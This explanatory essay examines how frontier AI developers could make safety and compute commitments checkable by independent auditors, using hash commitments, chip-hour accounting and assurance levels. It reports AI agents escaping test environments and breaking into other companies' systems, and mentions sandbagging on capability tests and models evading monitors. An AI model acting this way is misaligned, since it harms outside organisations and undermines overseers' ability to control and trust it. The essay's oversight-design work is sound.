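# How frontier AI companies could prove compliance with an agreement to independent auditors

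## What makes a compliance signal verifiable

AI verification is the practice of checking whether an organisation that builds or runs AI systems does what it claims to do. The organisation is called the developer, and the independent party that checks it is called the auditor. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. A developer that wants to be trusted tries to produce a compliance signal, which consists of a public statement that it is keeping a commitment and evidence that the auditor can test.

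Suppose several developers agree not to train any model above a certain size, and one of them announces that its models are under the limit. What would an outsider need in order to believe that claim?

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by repeatedly running data through the model and correcting it. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers. Both run on AI chips, specialised processors that data centres hold by the thousand, and their size is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they take. If the agreed limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, a run at the limit would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips working for a little over three months.

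The number is realistic. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently stated that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders cannot check this statement, and the words "most" and "released" leave room for larger models and for models that were never released. To believe a claim without those gaps, outsiders would need to know how many chips the developer controls and what those chips did all year, and they would need some assurance that nobody had altered the records afterwards.

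### From agreement to public statement

A verifiable signal passes through several hands, and most people see only its two ends.

| Step | In the example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Everyone |
| Claim | "From 1 January to 10 April, no training run on any chip we own or rent exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP" | Everyone |
| Evidence | Chip inventory, job logs, training code and data, saved copies of the weights | The developer; the auditor sees some of it, or only fingerprints of it |
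| Test | The auditor compares the logs with the inventory and re-runs a sample of jobs | The auditor; the developer knows the method but not the sample |
| Public statement | The auditor's finding, with its method and margin of error | Everyone |

A claim, in this sense, is a precise statement about conduct that evidence can show to be true or false. This definition follows *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Of the paper's examples of developers' promises, an auditor could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but not a promise to act in line with society's interests. The paper also borrows a scheme from safety engineering in which an explicit argument has to connect the evidence to the claim. A log that lists no run above the limit supports the developer's claim only if the log covers every chip, which has to be established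 with evidence from outside the log.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a chain, which starts with a company's internal log of its workloads and ends in a public disclosure.

### Why an assertion is not enough

A developer's announcement that it complied is not evidence of compliance on its own, because a developer that had broken the limit would make the same announcement just as easily. If an outsider initially puts the chance of compliance at 70 percent, a press release that compliers and violators are equally certain to issue leaves that estimate unchanged. Passing a test that 95 percent of compliers and 20 percent of violators would pass raises it to about 92 percent.

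The economics behind this goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, an employer can see workers' schooling but not whether their productivity is 1 or 2. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y** units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no schooling if 2 − *y** < 1, and the more productive workers get *y** units if 2 − *y**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y** is between 1 and 2, and in that range schooling separates the two groups perfectly, although in the model it makes nobody more productive.

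A signal separates compliers from violators by being harder or more expensive for violators to send. An audit fee of ten million dollars that both would pay doesn't distinguish them. In the policy literature on "costly signals", a 2023 brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes large investments in testing facilities, but a rich violator could build those too. The brief also lists commitments that require continued effort or spending, such as sustained verification and accounting for the use of chips. These look more promising because a violator has to keep forging records for as long as a complier keeps true ones.

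A false claim of compliance costs a developer more than a true one mostly because the breach might be exposed. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a paper about AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another, shows that overclaiming is unprofitable when its cost *c* exceeds its gain *g*. For a developer that trains a forbidden model, *c* is roughly the chance that the auditor finds the breach multiplied by what the developer then loses. A 5 percent chance of losing $10 billion comes to $500 million, so a developer that expects the model to earn more than that has a reason to train it. The paper concedes that where nobody can devise a credible challenge, *c* stays low and the problem may have no solution.

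The auditor should plan for what Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may profit from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The auditor therefore has to make cheating detectable, not impossible. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a party can send a signal without performing the act it stands for, and the auditor should assess this for any proposed signal. A training record from which the auditor can reproduce part of the model is much less fakeable than a published FLOP figure, which is about as easy to fake as a signal can be.

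### Correctness and completeness

If the developer in the example has 100,000 chips, they can supply 240 million chip-hours over the 100 days of its claim. The developer declares one training run of 40 million chip-hours, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 120 million chip-hours of inference for customers. The auditor tests both entries, and both are true. But the declaration does not account for the other 80 million chip-hours, enough for a second training run of about 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer may therefore have broken the agreement even though every number it declared is true.

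The developer's declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, but it isn't complete, because it leaves out something relevant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on correctness and completeness, two concepts adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

Completeness is the harder of the two, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving it has no such capability may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. Tracking chip use partly solves this problem because the number of chips is finite, and any chip-hour the auditor can tie to a permitted job cannot have gone into a forbidden one. In the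 example, the auditor needs to account for only a little over 71 percent of the 240 million chip-hours, because once the unexplained remainder falls below 69 million, it is too small to contain a run above the limit.

That margin depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the auditor would have to account for 97 percent of the chip-hours, and ordinary idleness and breakdowns could easily use up the remaining 3 percent. This is why backslashN took Anthropic's statement as bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute, the processing power of AI chips. If developers can build leading models with less compute, a dangerous training run fits into fewer unaccounted chip-hours.

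The arithmetic also holds only if the developer has no chips beyond those it declares. Baker and colleagues therefore split completeness into two requirements, that known chips have no undeclared uses and that there are no unknown chips. They also split the checking of declared work in two, since a developer may lie about a job or may truthfully describe a job that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices. A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these four routes the auditor checks worst, so the scheme's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. The chance can be lower still if the developer spreads a violation thinly over several routes. Any scheme must also deal with chips sold before it began. Shavit observed in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the security features his design needs and some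 in places that governments could not trace. Those chips limit how small a training run an auditor can hope to detect.

### Checking without publishing

Developers will not show the auditor everything, although that is the obvious remedy. A total of chip-hours reveals little, but details of how the chips were used are far more sensitive. To confirm that 40 million chip-hours went into a particular training run, an auditor would want the code, the training data and intermediate copies of the weights. Someone with that access could take the model by copying its weights and learn from the code how to build the next one. To confirm that another 120 million chip-hours served customers, the auditor would want a sample of what customers typed.

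Harack and colleagues call the equivalent problem between states the transparency-security tradeoff, and they cite cases in which it hindered verification. Iraq under Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly for fear that they would learn how his security apparatus worked. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification procedure, in part because an effective one would have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal strategic information.

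The more irrelevant material a check exposes, the more verification conflicts with secrecy. A check that revealed only whether the developer complied would involve no tradeoff, and much of the engineering in this field tries to get close to that. Secrecy has to protect both sides, though. The developer wants to be sure that the auditor's test cannot extract its weights, while the auditor may need to hide the test's details so that the developer cannot prepare for it. The better a scheme protects the evidence, the harder it is for anyone else to repeat the check. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor is trustworthy.

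A developer can use a hash commitment to show an auditor that a file has not changed since an earlier date, without having to reveal the file on that date. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its fingerprint, and in practice any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. Suppose a file contains only the digit 2, the number of large training runs a developer carried out in March. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, its fingerprint begins d4735e3a. If someone changes the 2 to a 1, the fingerprint begins 6b86b273. If the developer gives the auditor the first fingerprint in April and the edited file in June, the auditor can hash the file and see that the fingerprints differ. (Real schemes mix random characters into the file first, since the auditor could otherwise hash 1, 2 and 3 in turn and see which one matched.) The fingerprint does not show that the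 file was accurate or complete, so a developer could still commit to a false log or one that omits half the chips.

### Where the approach comes from

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, because the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, much as the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states declare their nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declarations. Later, under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random and in return could inspect American ones. None of these checks was meant to provide certainty. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate's treaty hearings in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he still recommended the missile treaty under consideration.

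The comparison with arms control has limits. Brundage and colleagues point out that no outside power can force a state to honour an arms treaty, so states rely on the threat of breaking it too. A company answers to courts and regulators, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But compliance is harder to verify, because data, code and finished models cost almost nothing to copy. Chips are the exception, since inspectors can count and track them. Harack and colleagues also caution that where states did agree to restrain an important military technology, the agreements were very limited in ambition.

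In 2020, Brundage and colleagues from about 30 institutions, including OpenAI and Google, applied this idea to AI developers. Companies had been publishing ethical principles that outsiders could not hold them to, so the group looked for ways companies could prove their conduct. Their ten recommendations include third-party audits, audit trails for safety-critical systems and, closest to the example here, a detailed public estimate of the computing power used for a single project. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Three years later, Shavit applied the general idea to one kind of rule, limits on large training runs, by designing a way to verify compliance and listing the technical problems that had to be solved before it would work.

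In a 2025 survey, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification and judged that developers or states could probably get around the hardware-based ones until research made substantial progress. In another survey that year, Harack and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort might change this. Both groups assumed an opponent with the resources of a government, which is a harsher test than most companies would pose. Experts disagreed more about the most ambitious hardware, with estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

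On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI companies requested US government support for technology to pace automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building one of the pilot systems. David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-specialist who reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks verification tools are still not ready to deploy. David argues that a treaty to pause training signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that working verification would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

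## Writing a commitment so that it can be checked

Engineers can build a test only when they know what it has to show. Some verification tools could check several different rules, but others fit only one claim, so Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most to them. The most prominent commitment that the leading developers have signed doesn't specify what a test would have to show. It contains no numbers, and it had no dates until December.

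### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, commits companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, to four layers of controls and audits:

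1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
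3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The wording on hacking follows a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

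Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility of the measures later becoming law.

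The audit promise is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, and the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer that planned to test its models once a year, and did so, would pass the audit.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

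The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But as Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could comply by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit then took years. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, because a company that never holds the meeting can say that it aimed to. Each company also hires its own auditor, and the announced terms don't require a licensed one.

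### Calls for a slower pace

The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. Proposals for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, have come from elsewhere, including the companies' own staff.

The request for US government support described above comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao) and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government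 to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which they believe the world lacks.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the number of signatories soon passed 1,200, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording. But the statement commits its signatories to nothing, so an auditor has nothing to check. The signatories' premise is largely right about hardware, where the 2025 surveys also found the tools immature. Companies could still write checkable commitments now, because careful wording needs no new technology. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, comes close to saying this in a comment beside his signature, where he writes that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the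 government gets involved.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* that legislators from California, Illinois and New York called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework on 4 September. Developers and policymakers would negotiate a shared pace of development, and independent third parties would verify compliance. The framework would also include a reporting standard for "misalignment incidents". Mills adds that the states currently lack the authority to impose the framework.

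A commitment to a "shared pace" still has to specify how pace is measured. If it is measured by the time between releases, an auditor can easily check the release dates, but a developer could keep building stronger models and using them privately. Training compute would be harder to hide, but it tracks capability only loosely. Test scores are closest to what people worry about, but the parties would have to agree on the tests and stop developers from deliberately scoring low.

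### The parts of a checkable claim

A complete claim specifies an act or quantity, a threshold, the sites, affiliates and period it covers, the evidence the developer must provide, and the finding that would count as a breach. The table below shows these parts for the training limit from the previous section and for the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

| Part | "No training run on any chip we own or rent exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP" | "Hire an external auditor" |
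|---|---|---|
| Act or quantity | Operations used in one training run | Hiring |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | One auditor |
| Sites and affiliates | Every chip owned or rented | Each signatory; affiliates unclear |
| Period | 1 January to 10 April | By 31 December 2026; no end date for the audit |
| Evidence owed | None stated | None stated |
| Test of breach | Implied: any larger run | Implied: no auditor by the date |

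The training limit is much better than the other commitment, but it is still incomplete. Two more sentences would fix it: "Each week we will give the auditor fingerprints of all job logs, and we will keep the logs for twelve months. We are in breach if the auditor finds a run above the limit, or if more than 69 million of our chip-hours are unaccounted for." The last condition matters most, because without it a developer that lost its logs would be less likely to be found in breach than one that kept them.

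A commitment has to specify in advance what evidence will be used to check it, because missing logs can't be created after the fact. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, on similar grounds, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

The commitment needs a rule for measurement error. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the auditor can measure a training run only to within 5 percent. A reading of 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP then doesn't show that the developer crossed the limit. The parties can agree that only a reading above 1.05 × 10²⁶ counts as a breach, or they can set the developer's working limit 5 percent lower. If they don't settle this in advance, they will argue about it when a reading is slightly above the limit.

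The scope of a commitment can be unclear because corporate structures change. xAI signed the accord in September, but the December list of companies names its parent, SpaceX, instead. A promise about "our chips" could cover quite different machines depending on which of the two made it. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing on a large scale, are not signatories, so a developer's promise covers the chips in their data centres only if it includes rented chips.

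### Sorting commitments by how well they can be checked

Amodo gives three examples of claims that verification tools might support: that certain chips only run inference, that the model on those chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. An auditor can test the first by comparing declared inference with the capacity of the chips, the second by comparing the model in use with a fingerprint of the approved weights, and the third by re-running part of the training to see whether the agreed code and data give the same result. These tests are difficult, and an auditor may lack the access or equipment to do them, but two competent auditors with the same evidence should reach the same answer.

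Auditors may disagree about whether controls are "robust" or a risk is "acceptable". An auditor's informed opinion on such questions is still worth having, but its value depends on the auditor's competence and independence, and an outsider has little idea how often a careless developer would receive a favourable one.

The Hugging Face incident shows the difference. Duball relays a New York Times report that concerns about model cybersecurity among OpenAI's staff went unheeded months before the break-in. The company could argue that it had robust controls at that time by pointing to the staff whose job was to raise such concerns, but whether it had replied to them in writing before testing went ahead is a yes-or-no question.

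A promise to delay is hard to check because the delay is measured against what the company would otherwise have done. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic is postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. An auditor with access to the chips could probably confirm that no such run began before January, but could not confirm that it would otherwise have begun in November unless the company had deposited a dated plan beforehand. An agreement on pacing is therefore easier to check if it specifies acts and dates, not the length of the delay.

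### A speed limit on AI-led research

The same announcement includes a commitment that is only partly checkable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's), speed limits, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces better models, which then do the research faster.

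Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short delay. For 14 days after it trains "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company's own delay could get longer.

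Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude models to reach a decisive level. At fourteen days per generation, the delay would total 84 days. The legal minimum that Amodei proposes would raise the total to between 360 and 540 days, which is still modest if the danger is as great as Häggström believes.

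However long the wait, an auditor would have trouble checking the rest of the sentence. The company presumably judges which models advance the frontier. Training also has no clear end, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main run and can use intermediate copies before that run is over. The word "aimed" is even harder to check. Suppose an engineer asks the new model to speed up a program that loads data. A safety team uses the program first, and the team training the next model uses it later. The log would contain the request and the code, but it would not show what the work was for.

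A drafter can avoid the question of purpose by restricting access: "For 14 days after we save the final weights, only accounts on a list held by the auditor may use the model, and nobody who works on training may be on the list." The auditor can compare the list with access logs and check by fingerprint that everyone else is still using the older model. This rule is cruder than the original, because it would keep training staff from using the model for safety work, while a safety researcher could still pass a good idea on to them. Limiting the compute that goes into research is another possible substitute, but it has its own problems of definition.

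### Rewriting a promise to monitor model safety

The four claims below are one attempt to break down the accord's promise of internal controls in a similar way. They would apply to every site and affiliate of the developer from 1 February to 31 July 2027. Their figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence owed | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| "We will run the agreed cyber, biological and chemical tests on every model when its training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, at each doubling after that, and at the end." | Dated results; a saved copy of the weights at each point | A missing test, or a score that the auditor cannot reproduce within the agreed margin |
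| "Our monitors will flag within one hour any connection from a test environment to an unapproved address." | Network logs, with weekly fingerprints | The monitors miss more than one of 20 connections that the auditor makes without warning |
| "A named person will answer every serious alert in writing within 14 days." | A dated register of alerts and answers | A serious alert with no answer after 14 days |
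| "Each month the board committee will receive a list of all unanswered alerts." | The committee's papers | An unanswered alert missing from the list |

Under the testing claim, a model whose training ends at 10²⁶ FLOP would go through five rounds of tests, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and on completion. The auditor could repeat the tests on one of the saved copies, chosen at random.

The figures in the monitoring claim assume that the monitors catch each planted connection with probability *p*, independently of the others. The developer then passes with probability *p*²⁰ + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*). Monitors that catch 99 percent of connections pass about 98 percent of the time, and monitors that catch 80 percent pass about 7 percent of the time. The test separates good monitoring from mediocre monitoring quite well if the auditor's connections resemble those a real model would make. However, a model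 trying to avoid notice might well do something the auditor had not thought of.

The rewriting loses a good deal. It drops alignment, because the claims contain no agreed test for it. It also replaces the accord's promise that models will not hack anything with a promise that monitors will notice certain connections, which is easier to check but less valuable. The claims cover only dangers that someone thought to list, and a list from early 2026 could easily have included people misusing models to attack computers but left out models that break out of their own tests. Deciding which alerts are "serious" still takes judgement, so a developer with too many unanswered alerts could rate some of them as minor.

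### Rules kept only in the letter

That last trick illustrates a general objection to precise rules, which is that a developer can see exactly how much it can do without breaking them. A company subject to the training limit could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or split a larger run in two and call the results separate models. A company subject to the 14-day rule could do its most useful research with a copy saved the day before training officially ended. Both would pass their audits, and the public might be worse informed than with no audit, because a pass would look like evidence of restraint.

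Precise rules also go out of date. Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Numerical limits are especially prone to this. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

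*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an evidence dilemma for lawmakers, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed. California responded by letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step that will need strengthening, particularly against recursive self-improvement.

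An agreement could combine the two kinds of wording, with a broad duty to monitor model safety and narrow claims that set a minimum. The auditor would give a yes or no on each claim and a reasoned opinion on the duty. The developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and started a sister model the next day would meet the narrow claim but get an unfavourable opinion on the duty. The parties would revise the numbers on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and each new number would apply only to later periods, so that nobody could excuse an old breach by changing the rule. They would also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a new number, because if the old limit lapsed, a company could escape it by stalling.

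This seems a good answer to the objection, but it works only if somebody can act on an unfavourable opinion, and the accord gives nobody outside the company that power. Still, the accord's regular meetings on standards could handle the revisions, and the minimum standards due on 31 January could contain the numbers. But those standards are internal, so unless the companies coordinate, each of the six auditors may be checking a different set of rules.

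## Audits based on access to non-public information

To find out whether a developer's safety controls work, an auditor needs material that the public never sees, such as alert registers, records of decisions and unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which an outside party examines confidential information, verifies the developer's safety and security claims, and publishes a conclusion for people who can't see the evidence. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. These audits need no new hardware, so they can begin now, but their value depends on how much the auditor can see and who decides that.

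### The steps of an audit

The table below outlines an audit of one claim from the previous section, that a named person will answer every serious safety alert in writing within 14 days.

| Step | What the auditor does | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agrees which claims, models, sites and dates to cover | Its consent, and knowledge of which systems exist |
| Documents | Reads the alert register, policies and incident reports | Which files it hands over, and what it blacks out |
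| Staff | Interviews the people who handle alerts | Who is available, and whether they feel free to talk |
| Systems and models | Uses internal tools and the models themselves | Permissions, and which versions the auditor gets |
| Tests | Checks a sample of alerts and plants some of its own | The test environment, and sometimes the timing |
| Draft findings | Sends the developer a draft so that it can correct errors | Which points it disputes |
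| Company's response | Records what the developer fixes or rejects | The content and speed of the response |
| Published opinion | States its conclusion, method and limits | Redactions, and in some contracts a veto |

Control over an audit's scope probably matters most, because an auditor cannot ask to see a system it doesn't know about. Developers keep many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and copies with different safeguards for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Such an audit can mislead even if every detail is accurate. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

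Sampling has a similar weakness. If the register lists 600 serious alerts and 30 of them went unanswered, an auditor that picks 60 at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 30. If the developer picks the 60, it can leave out all 30. If staff never entered the unanswered alerts in the register, no sample from it will reveal them, and the auditor would have to find them another way, such as by asking the engineers who were on duty.

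An auditor who can ask follow-up questions depends less on what the company thought to hand over. The nonprofit METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received drafts of the company's report with and without redactions. It then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times.

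An auditor that can only use the model learns much less. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model and see its answers. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and did so well that METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

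The draft stage is useful when the auditor can publish what changed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR had seen redacted passages and a draft internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. In May, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Readers can therefore see the criticism and its effect, whereas the final versions alone would have looked like simple agreement.

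Companies can also influence which audits become public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Participants could leave without public notice. That may have made it easier to recruit them, but if companies with bad results leave, the ones that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

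### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion based on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. The dates are their January 2026 estimates, and the last two dates depend on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what it can establish | What it can miss | When feasible |
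|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, safety documents, logs, compute records, staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rule | Undisclosed training runs, problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
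| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | The company complied even if it was trying hard to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

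AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements as true. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that the model it examined is the one customers use. But it still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

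Under that assumption, AAL-2 is not enough to check the training limit in the first section, because the auditor could miss an undeclared training run. That check requires at least AAL-3 and a reliable account of the company's chips. AAL-2 would probably be enough to show that an honest but disorganised company had stopped responding to its alerts.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could each cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so secrecy and a shortage of qualified auditors look like bigger obstacles than money.

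The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and counts METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first audits to reach it. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They mainly tested models and paid little attention to how companies made decisions. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The levels specify access and methods, which are easier to define than reliability. There have been too few audits to measure how often an AAL-2 audit misses a real violation.

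### Reviewing a company's own safety framework

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do when a model crosses a set threshold of danger. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that an outside party assess whether the company follows its framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The reviews would also cost money, increase the risk of leaks and possibly damage the company's reputation, though they think practices from other industries could reduce some of these problems.

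The proposal allows minimalist, more ambitious or comprehensive reviews, depending on how a company answers six practical questions. The answers in this table are illustrative.

| Question | A light review | A demanding review |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | One firm with general audit experience | A team that includes AI and security specialists |
| What evidence does it use? | Documents that the company supplies | Documents, interviews, logs and access to models |
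| How does it assess compliance? | Yes or no for each commitment | Yes or no, with an opinion on how well the company did |
| What does it disclose? | The overall result | Findings, method and a description of each redaction |
| How does it affect decisions? | The board receives a copy | The company delays a release until it fixes serious failures |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Once a year, before major releases and after serious incidents |

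The evidence auditors can see and the timing of the audit probably matter most. A specialist team that sees only the company's own summary can do little more than check it for consistency, and even a thorough review cannot stop a release if it is completed afterward. Publishing the findings matters too, but a company could start by giving its board the full findings and the public a short version.

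A review of this kind cannot make up for a weak framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays two objections from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. He said that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and that a second, weaker framework had no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, a company can comply fully with a promise it has just weakened, so a reviewer should report changes to the framework along with compliance.

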